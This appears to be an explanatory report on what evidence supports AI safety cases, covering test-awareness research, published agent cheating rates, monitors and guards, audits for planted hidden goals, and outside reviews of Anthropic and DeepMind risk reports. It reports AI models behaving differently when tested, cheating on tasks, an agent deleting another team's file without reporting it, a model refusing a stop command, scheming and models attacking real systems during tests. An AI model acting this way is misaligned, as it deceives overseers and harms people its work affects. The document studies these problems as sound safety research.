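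A model can process test prompts and real prompts differently without mentioning it, so reading what it writes is not enough to detect the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple program to distinguish tests from real use by looking at a model's internal activity. The program scored above 0.7 for all six models they tried.

These results do not show how often models act on the difference. Li and colleagues asked their models directly whether a transcript came from a test, so the models may recognise tests less often when nobody asks. On the other hand, the researchers had to assume that the models answered honestly. Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour. This is good evidence that recognition can affect behaviour,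 but the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

A model that suspects it is being tested could look either better or worse than it is. It might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nobody in a simulation can get hurt. It might also hide an ability that would worry its developer. For a safety case, the main danger is a model that passes the test but would cause harm in real use.

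### How much a pass is worth

A pass is stronger evidence that a model is safe when dangerous models pass less often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and safe models always pass.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models that pass | 90% | 10% |
| Safe models that pass | 950 | 950 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 45 | 5 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 45/995 ≈ 4.5% | 5/955 ≈ 0.5% |

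Passing Test A barely changes the original 5% probability that the model is dangerous, while passing Test B reduces it by about nine-tenths. A safe model is about 1.1 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass Test A, and about 10 times as likely to pass Test B (these are the likelihood ratios). Philosophers would say that confidence based on Test A lacks sensitivity, because we would probably be confident even if the model were dangerous.

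A developer might hope to make up for a weak test by repeating it. If a dangerous model had a fresh 90% chance of passing each time, 22 passes on Test A would be worth about as much as one on Test B. But the repeats may share the same error. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models always recognise Test A and behave well, while the other 20% do not recognise it and have an even chance of passing each time. Together they pass 90% of the time on the first attempt, as before. After a million passes, the models that don't recognise the test have almost certainly been caught, but the rest have not:

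0.05 × 0.8 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 4.0%

The 3/n formula would put the failure rate below 3 in a million. That bound may be correct for the test, but the model still has a 4% chance of being dangerous in real use.

Nobody knows what share of dangerous models would pass the tests AI companies use today. The scores in *EvalDetectBench* do not measure this, because a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. The 5% starting figure is also a guess. Someone who started at 50% would put the probability that the model is dangerous at about 47% after a pass on Test A, so two people can accept the same test result and reasonably disagree about releasing the model.

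### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, Gray Swan published the rates at which 20 models cheated when working as agents. Its researchers gave each model 25 scenarios and ran each version of a scenario five times. In one, the agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. According to Faisal, an agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios:

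| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures are useful to a company choosing a model because every model faced the same scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The gap between 0.8% and 50.9% is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to the 8.0% measured for Gemini 4 Neon.

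But an average can hide large differences between scenarios. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating in about 0.8% of runs in all 25. In the first case, 20% is the relevant rate for a buyer whose work resembles that one scenario. Buyers should therefore look at the results for each type of task, which Gray Swan also publishes.

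Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of the work that agents do. Even if a model never cheated in any of them, and Gray Swan had chosen them at random from all the tasks a buyer might assign, the upper limit would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

The model could still be prone to cheating on about one type of task in nine. Running the same 25 scenarios more often would not reduce that figure.

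Cheating rates can also change with the instructions and with how carefully someone checks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks and examined 1,518 runs individually. Under ordinary instructions, models cheated in 37.1% of successful runs, for example by finding a published solution online. An earlier study found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs on the same benchmark. When Kouremetis gave the models a strict warning, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. A buyer whose instructions differ from Gray Swan's could therefore see a different rate, and perhaps a different ranking.

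Cheating can make other test results misleading too, because a model that copies a solution may appear to have a skill it lacks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute found cheating in every one of its tests of what models can do.

A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other respects. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating but were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A company whose agents read emails from strangers might care more about that resistance.

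Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. Faisal describes Anthropic research that gives this view some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high cheating rate is direct evidence of a problem, but a low rate is weaker evidence of safety because the model might have recognised the test. Gray Swan's figures are therefore better for ruling models out than for showing that the remaining ones are safe.

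### Where a failure rate is the best evidence

Failure rates work well as evidence when failures are frequent, independent and easy to observe, and when the system and its use stay much the same. For driving, Kalra and Paddock thought that a few million miles without a failure could show acceptable rates of crashes and injuries, though not of deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, read their graph as requiring about 1 million miles for crashes, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Waymo's injury-crash rate is strong evidence because it is based on 183 crashes, and because an injury is harder to overlook than a subtly harmful answer from a chatbot.

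Many everyday uses of AI meet these conditions even better. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a program makes mistakes when it transcribes doctors' notes. If the program gets about 1% of words wrong, the hospital can estimate the error rate to within 20% by checking about 9,600 words, or roughly an hour of speech, which should contain about 96 errors. Errors tend to cluster in poor recordings, so the hospital should take a few words from each of many recordings and check more than 9,600 in total. It would have to repeat the check after a software update or if it hired doctors with unfamiliar accents, but that would take a few hours. For this purpose, a count of mistakes is more useful than any explanation of how the program works.

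## What evidence besides failure rates can an AI safety case offer?

Aircraft are safe because of the decisions engineers make throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses this example to criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far. Manufacturers do test aircraft, for example to see what a bird strike does to a propeller, but each test is one step in an argument that begins with the design.

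They mainly criticize a 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, the proposal by Buhl and colleagues, and later work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They say these researchers treat a model as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". Clymer's framework focuses on whether to release a model for a fixed period, with little on how the developer built it. It also covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that flatters its users could harm many of them psychologically without reaching that threshold.

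The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise do not seem to have published a direct reply, but AISI's description of safety cases partly answers the criticism. In one of its examples, engineers are deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank, and they consult a safety case that the developer has been updating throughout development. The critics also acknowledge that Buhl's group briefly discusses the earlier stages, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

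It is less clear whether AI developers can do what aircraft engineers do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers specify how an aircraft should behave before they build it, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. But developers still choose a model's training data, its tools and who can use it, and they can give reasons for those choices.

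Sometimes the reason will itself be a failure rate. As one example of reducing a risk, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The method cut the rate from more than 10% to less than 1%.

### Explaining why failures are rare

A low failure rate is a better guide to the future if someone can explain why it is low. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quantify the difference in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has roughly an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. But if engineers have also studied the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the system is likely to run for another 10n hours without failing.

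This holds even on pessimistic assumptions about the other 5%. If a faulty system fails at a steady rate and has a chance s of surviving the first n hours, the chance of surviving the next 10n is:

(0.95 + 0.05 × s^11) / (0.95 + 0.05 × s)

The result is lowest, at about 96%, when s is about 0.78. Almost all of that comes from the engineers' 95%, so the prediction is only as reliable as their reasons for that figure.

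A manufacturer can also build up evidence gradually. If a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin with. The manufacturer can then use the first year's record to support a prediction about the busier second year. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early customers bear more of the risk. Frequent software updates weaken the prediction, as they do any prediction based on past use.

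An AI system's safety is sometimes easy to explain. A model with no connection to outside networks cannot send stolen data over one, even if it tries. It is much harder to explain why a model that could do harm does not. Researchers can look for the reason in the model's internal activity. But of the 112 studies of safety cases that Lee and colleagues reviewed, they list only six that clearly use such evidence, compared with about 40 that use tests and similar observations.

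Google DeepMind tried another kind of explanation in 2025, in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was aware of its own situation and as skilled at concealment as the most capable people, and that Gemini did not have both abilities. If that is right, it gives a reason to expect safe behaviour in untested situations. But the evidence about Gemini's abilities came from tests of its behaviour, so the explanation is no stronger than those tests.

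### Guarding a model that nobody fully understands

Bloomfield and Rushby do not think engineers can currently understand a large neural network well enough to be confident that it has no serious faults. They recommend what they call the dependability approach, which limits how much anyone has to trust the network. Engineers surround it with simpler parts that they can check thoroughly, including guards that block dangerous outputs.

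*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that uses AI to stay stable in flight. A monitor can block any command for an unexpectedly large change of direction before it reaches the propellers. If the AI performs badly, the drone can switch to a conventional controller, which may be less adaptable but is easier to check.

Suppose the AI sends a dangerous command on one flight in 1,000, and the guard fails to block one such command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command reaches the propellers on one flight in 10 million. Showing this with test flights alone would take about 30 million flights without a failure. With a guard, the developer needs to show only a modest failure rate for the AI and can establish most of the remaining reduction in risk by analysing the guard, which is a much simpler device.

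This works best when a simple rule can identify danger. A guard on a driverless car needs the positions of other vehicles, which usually have to come from another AI system. Medical advice is also difficult to check with simple rules. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes an assistant for patients that gives each draft answer two risk scores and releases it only if both are low enough. If the AI that assigns the scores makes the same mistakes as the assistant, it may approve a bad answer. Using different systems probably helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby would not let a developer simply multiply the systems' failure rates.

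### Tests that catch planted faults

A test that finds nothing wrong is reassuring only if it would probably have found a fault had there been one. Researchers can check this by planting faults and seeing whether the test finds them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 language models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as secret political loyalties or excessive deference to users, and trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked. They then built an AI investigator that tries to discover each model's hidden behaviour.

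The investigator's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The investigator exposed models more easily when they had learned the behaviour from artificial documents than when they had learned it from demonstrations. Better adversarial training, which prepares a model for attempts to expose it, made the models even harder to expose.

Because of these differences, a developer who had tried the audit only on the easier models would overestimate how many dangerous models it catches, and so trust a clean result too much.

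Planted faults may also differ from real ones, because people can only plant faults they have thought of. An audit is clearly inadequate if it misses planted faults, but it could catch them all and still miss a fault that arose by accident during training.

### One hazard at a time

An overall failure rate can hide a serious problem among many trivial ones. Engineers avoid this by listing the hazards and setting requirements for each. Habli and colleagues show how this works for a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The system must therefore detect 95% of the active fires in its images, locate each to within 200 metres and alert the services within three hours of the fire's start. Another hazard is that firefighters go to a fire that doesn't exist, so the system must raise no more false alarms than the existing service,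 which averages 52 a month.

Some of these requirements are still rates, but each concerns a particular kind of harm. A system that never raised an alarm would do perfectly on the second hazard and fail completely on the first.

A demonstration can also reveal a hazard before anyone knows how common it is. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines software that lets a driver control a car by speaking to a language model. The researchers gave each of four models 30 spoken commands covering motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some models took many seconds to respond, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels more than 13 metres every second.

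The researchers wanted to show that these failures could happen and did not try to estimate how often they would. One refusal is enough to show that the hazard is real. Thirty successes would have been much weaker evidence of safety, because a model that fails on nearly one command in ten could still succeed on all 30 by luck.

The weak point of this approach is the list of hazards. Engineers often ask what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, engineers may also need to ask what would happen if an output were biased, offensive or a lie.

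Even experienced engineers leave things out. Bloomfield and Rushby say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced modern aircraft accidents to flaws in the requirements or in earlier steps such as hazard analysis. For example, the Boeing 737 MAX's engineers had not dealt properly with the danger from a single faulty sensor before its two fatal crashes.

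### Records of what developers decided

Two chatbots may give harmful answers equally often even if one developer compared several training methods and kept the safest, while the other never considered which method was safest. This matters when the developers release new versions, because only the first knows what to preserve.

*SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a Chinese medical model with unusually detailed records. For each question and answer that clinicians checked, the records include their scores, edits and decisions on disputed points. If the model later gives dangerous advice about a drug, its developers can look for related examples and find out why the clinicians approved them.

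But the developers built SafeMed-R1 on Qwen3-32B, an existing general-purpose model, and the clinicians' records cannot show how that model came to behave as it does. Feakins and colleagues see the same problem in the car industry. Carmakers used to control their software's development from the first data to the final test, whereas a carmaker that buys access to a language model usually knows little about its training. The researchers also cite a 2023 finding that training a model further on apparently harmless data could have unintended consequences.

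A developer can document every meeting and still choose the wrong safeguard. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that safety cases can become a paper exercise. Records are more useful when they include rejected options and unresolved objections, which an outsider can follow up.

### Learning from each failure

A count of failures does not show whether the same failure will happen again. Commercial aviation deals with this by investigating every incident, including minor ones that might be early signs of a catastrophe. The American regulator can then order airlines to correct the fault, or ground the aircraft, as it did with the 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some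 repairs are imperfect.

A company that wants credit for a repair needs evidence that it found the cause, as Waymo's recalls show. Waymo's taxis drove past stopped school buses again after an update that was supposed to prevent it. Lee and colleagues describe a system that kept crashing after long use. Its engineers suspected a memory fault, corrupted data or overheating, and their tests identified the memory fault. The crashes stopped after they updated the software that managed the memory.

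The cause of a bad answer from a language model is often harder to isolate. A developer can train the model to refuse the question that exposed the problem, but a slightly different question may still get a harmful answer. Patients who receive bad advice may not realise it, so many failures never reach an investigator. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed connected safety claims to monitoring after release.

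Some failures are too severe to allow even once, so no one can rely on learning from them. For these failures, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using near misses as warnings while there is still time to act.

### Someone who answers for the harm

Nearly 4,000 years ago, the Code of Hammurabi prescribed death for a builder whose badly built house collapsed and killed its owner. Modern safety engineering also makes someone answerable for risk. A named person or organisation, the risk owner, decides whether to accept the risk that remains after everyone has tried to reduce it. British regulators generally expect the risk owner to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

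A published failure rate does not identify who decided that it was low enough. Naming that person gives them a reason to look for problems before release, and gives injured people someone to hold responsible. A named person is only indirect evidence of safety, because they can be careless or mistaken, or may expect an insurer to pay.

The owner may also not understand the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a rushed company could produce a convincing safety case that no one there really understands, perhaps with AI writing much of it. They propose that the person who approves a release should sign a statement about their understanding. That person would have to explain the safety argument, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise it when the facts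 change. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

The researchers drafted such a statement for an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its software. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. They also found that the company would need a safety case for the underlying model, which leading AI developers do not currently give their customers. Without one, the company has to accept responsibility for a part it cannot examine.

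### Outsiders with access

Developers have commercial reasons to want a favourable conclusion, and people who have spent months building an argument easily overlook its flaws. Outsiders can look at the argument afresh. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with six reviewers working about one day a week over three months.

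One of their objections drew on an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had to conceal anything to cause that damage, which casts doubt on the claim that a model could cause severe harm only if it were exceptionally good at concealment. More tests of Gemini's ability to hide its actions would not have revealed this problem, because the objection is to the reasoning that connected the tests to the claim.

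The reviewers worked mainly from published documents, so they could not tell whether DeepMind had unpublished material, such as a fuller hazard analysis, that answered some of their questions. They suggest giving trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence. A company that releases several models a year may also not want to wait for a review, since one round took four person-months of work.

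### Putting the evidence together

A folder full of test results, records and reviews still needs an argument that connects each item to the claim. Lee and colleagues offer a classification to help with this. A claim might be that a system is safe in general, that it is safe within stated limits, or that it lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. The argument might compare it with another system, explain the cause of past failures or show that several safeguards work together. The evidence falls into seven families:

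- tests and user studies
- comparisons with people or other systems
- mathematical models of risk
- expert judgment
- formal proofs
- data from real use
- studies of a model's internals

A developer can use the list to notice what is missing, but it does not measure how strong each item is. In one sample argument, the premises are that a system follows the company's safety framework and that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The argument is valid, but the second premise assumes most of what the company needs to prove. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in the studies they reviewed, many of which claimed that one system was no worse than another without showing that the second was safe.

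Habli and colleagues propose the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument to connect the parts of a safety case. It has four linked modules. One covers whether the benefits and risks are fair to everyone affected, and another covers the whole system and its surroundings. A third covers AI models built for one purpose, and a fourth covers general-purpose models.

The module on surroundings can reveal problems that tests of a model would miss. For example, hospital rules may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug through a drip. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start at once and write the prescription later. An AI system that waited for the prescription would follow the rule but might delay urgent treatment.

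Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, is stricter about whether the argument works. Its users search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. The CrowdStrike accident is a defeater for DeepMind's claim about concealment. The developer has to answer each defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk. The aim is to reach a point where no credible new information would change the conclusion. Users also weigh each piece of evidence, for example by its likelihood ratio.

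Small doubts add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to part of an argument that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each:

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

With 95% confidence in each component, overall confidence falls to about 70%. The researchers doubted that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in judgments about future events. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could help, because the claim might still be supported if one of them failed.

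It is also uncertain how much safety cases improve safety. Habli and colleagues favour them, but acknowledge critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work. Industries have adopted them mostly because they seem sensible.

### A medical advice assistant

A medical advice chatbot shows how these kinds of evidence could work together. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports that doctors reviewed 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 patient questions and judged between 5% and 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Those chatbots are now old, so suppose a company has a better one that a chain of clinics wants to offer its patients.

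The company tests it on 10,000 questions and finds 20 harmful answers, a rate of 0.2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for similar questions is probably between 0.12% and 0.31%. The company can therefore claim, on statistics alone, that fewer than one answer in 300 is harmful. If patients ask 50,000 questions a month, the clinics should expect about 100 harmful answers.

The rate may change when the clinics connect the assistant to their own documents. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), the rate of high-risk errors was 12.0% when models answered without reference material, 9.6% with a standard system for finding documents, and 2.6% when they received clean evidence. A more elaborate system was slightly more accurate than the standard one but made slightly more high-risk errors, so the company cannot use accuracy as a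 measure of safety.

To make a fuller case, the company first claims only that this version of the assistant is safe enough to answer adults' questions about common medicines and minor illnesses, in English, at these clinics for the next six months. The company then examines the 20 harmful answers and finds 12 wrong doses, five missed emergencies and three pieces of advice that were dangerous for a particular patient. It deals with each hazard separately.

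| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | A conventional program copies doses from a table that pharmacists have approved. The model never writes the number. | Engineers review the program and test every entry. | The model may confuse two medicines with similar names. |
| Missed emergency | A separate check looks for warning signs, such as chest pain, and tells the patient to call an ambulance. | Nurses write 1,000 descriptions of emergencies, many in indirect language. | Patients may use words that the nurses did not think of. |
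| Advice that is wrong for this patient | The assistant asks about pregnancy, other illnesses and other medicines, and refers complicated cases to a pharmacist. | Clinicians pose as patients who leave out important facts. | Some patients will not know the answers. |

The table of doses is an example of the dependability approach, since an error by the model can no longer produce an invented number. The check for emergencies needs more evidence because it has to interpret ordinary language. The company makes ten altered copies of the whole assistant, each playing down a different kind of emergency, and gives them to testers who do not know what is wrong. The testers catch nine but miss the one that plays down the signs of a stroke, so the company adds more questions about strokes and repeats the exercise with new copies.

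The company keeps a record of the designs it rejected, including a more accurate version that made more high-risk errors. After release, clinicians investigate complaints and also read a random sample of conversations every week, because patients will not notice every bad answer. The company looks for the cause of any serious error, and has agreed in advance which errors will make it switch the assistant off.

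Outside pharmacists and safety engineers then look for defeaters, with access to the test results and the system. One points out that the supplier of the underlying model could change it without warning, so the company gets a contract that fixes the version and adds a condition that the safety case lapses if the model changes. Another notices that staff wrote all the test questions in clear English, so the company collects questions from real patients, with their permission, and tests the assistant again.

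The developer should recalculate the failure rate using new questions, because it designed the safeguards around the mistakes that the original 10,000 exposed. On 10,000 new questions, the assistant gives six harmful answers. The measured rate is now 0.06%, and the true rate is probably between 0.02% and 0.13%. At 50,000 questions a month, a rate of 0.06% would still mean about 30 harmful answers.

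To decide whether to accept this, the clinics' medical director needs to know how serious the remaining errors are, and whether patients would otherwise see a pharmacist, search the internet or get no advice. If most of the six errors involved people who take several medicines, she could send those patients to a pharmacist and approve the assistant for everyone else.

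## How have safety arguments for deployed AI models been received?

A few AI companies have published arguments that a model is safe enough to use, and outsiders have examined some of them closely. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act against its developer's intentions in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by secretly weakening safety research or copying itself out of the company. They judged this risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

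Anthropic called its document on Opus 4 a risk report rather than a safety case because it described the level of risk without arguing that the risk met a target set in advance. Anthropic (2025) had concluded that Opus 4 was not capable enough for company policy to require such an argument, so the report was practice for later models and no decision depended on it yet.

The argument included three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals. The report then covered nine ways that sabotage could happen. The evidence included tests of the model's abilities, audits for hidden goals, trials with planted faults, its behaviour in public use and descriptions of the company's safeguards.

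METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Its reviewers raised six significant and 17 minor issues with an earlier draft, and three significant and nine minor issues with the final one, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR's reviewers also found a mistake. They asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look innocent. A model trained that way might learn to leave out bad motives. Anthropic first said that the amount of such rewarding had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised the report. More tests of the finished model might not have revealed this. But METR still relied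 heavily on what Anthropic told it, and managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers.

METR's main remaining concern was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal by habit, without writing any reasoning about it. METR was also unimpressed by the trials with planted faults, because the behaviours the auditors caught were common and easy to trigger. Catching those was little evidence that the auditors would catch subtle or rare ones.

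### Sixteen employees

Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026 about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its first major objection was that Anthropic's search for bad goals might have missed them, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested.

METR also knew of less serious misbehaviour that the search had missed. In one set of its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic had never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion.

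The second major objection was that Anthropic had offered little evidence of what the model could not do. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents, which was evidence from outside the report. That record of past use is fairly weak evidence here, since a model with hidden goals might easily behave well for a few weeks.

METR was harsher about another Anthropic document, the February 2026 risk report. In one section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none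 of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim. Its objections fall into four groups:

| Weakness | What METR objected to |
|---|---|
| Weak numbers | Only 16 people took part, and the lowest probability they could choose was "<50%". |
| Weak reasoning | AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. Anthropic also assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. |
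| Reliance on staff opinion | METR's earlier trials with programmers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer, and Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. |
| Missing information | One of the five employees never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". |

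The answer options alone kept the survey from supporting the claim. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen "<50%", even though 40% is not very low.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed, so its agreement does not mean that Anthropic had argued its case well.

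METR published a second version of this review to account for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It dropped the complaint about the miscounted employee and a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when describing the survey. The other objections remained, and METR recommended that people read the original version. The corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate without improving the survey itself. Anthropic's changes to the sabotage report went further, leading METR to withdraw two significant issues and six minor ones, including a complaint that Anthropic had not said clearly enough which abilities sabotage would require.

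### A structured review of DeepMind's argument

The outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro had much less contact with the company than METR had with Anthropic. DeepMind had argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary combination of awareness and skill at concealment. The reviewers used the Assurance 2.0 method to look for reasons this argument could be wrong, and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

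The method requires reviewers to establish what an argument covers before they judge the evidence, and they found many of the problems at this stage. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide whether to release Gemini or had written it as a research exercise. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It said the argument applied to "internal deployment", but this could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search and Android. Test results that are adequate for a few research teams might not be adequate for the whole company.

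As counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional concealment, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe financial harm, which was losses of more than $1 billion. But CrowdStrike's faulty update caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone, so their objection holds without Knight Capital.

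The reviewers then separated what the tests measured from what DeepMind concluded. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini was not exceptionally good at concealment in DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack that skill in real use. They gave these judgments in words because they thought likelihood ratios would be too subjective. The two reviewers who tried weighing the evidence formally found the exercise helpful but its results not directly useful.

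The reviewers also prepared three counterarguments: that DeepMind relied too much on tests, expected too much of human supervision, and gave evidence about the model but not about the organisation that built it. But they applied the standard for a real deployment decision, which would be too strict if DeepMind intended only a research exercise. They praised DeepMind's argument for being unusually explicit, which also helped them find more faults in it.

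### The gap Anthropic disclosed

A risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 revealed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons had not covered the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people with access generated about 133 million exchanges.

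Anthropic used a Claude model to search these exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from other people who were deliberately testing the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The platforms thus had a good record for eleven months while an important safeguard was off, so nobody could have discovered the gap by counting injuries. Anthropic's February report also missed it, because the company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. METR could hardly have caught the omission, since it had not reviewed that report's sections on biological weapons. Anthropic has now raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

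Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that neither term had a strict definition. He thought better of the company for revealing so much, but became slightly less confident that the risk was low because he had expected stronger arguments.

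The cybersecurity incidents also cast doubt on how thoroughly Anthropic had checked its own records. In July, it disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained access to the internet during tests and attacked real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not yet found this incident in March, when METR took some reassurance from the model's public record.

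Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to require an outside review of the August report but had not used it. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, but it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's.

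Better access exposed a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress, caused by AI doing the research, as an early warning of danger. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was close to Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close the company might be to its warning level.

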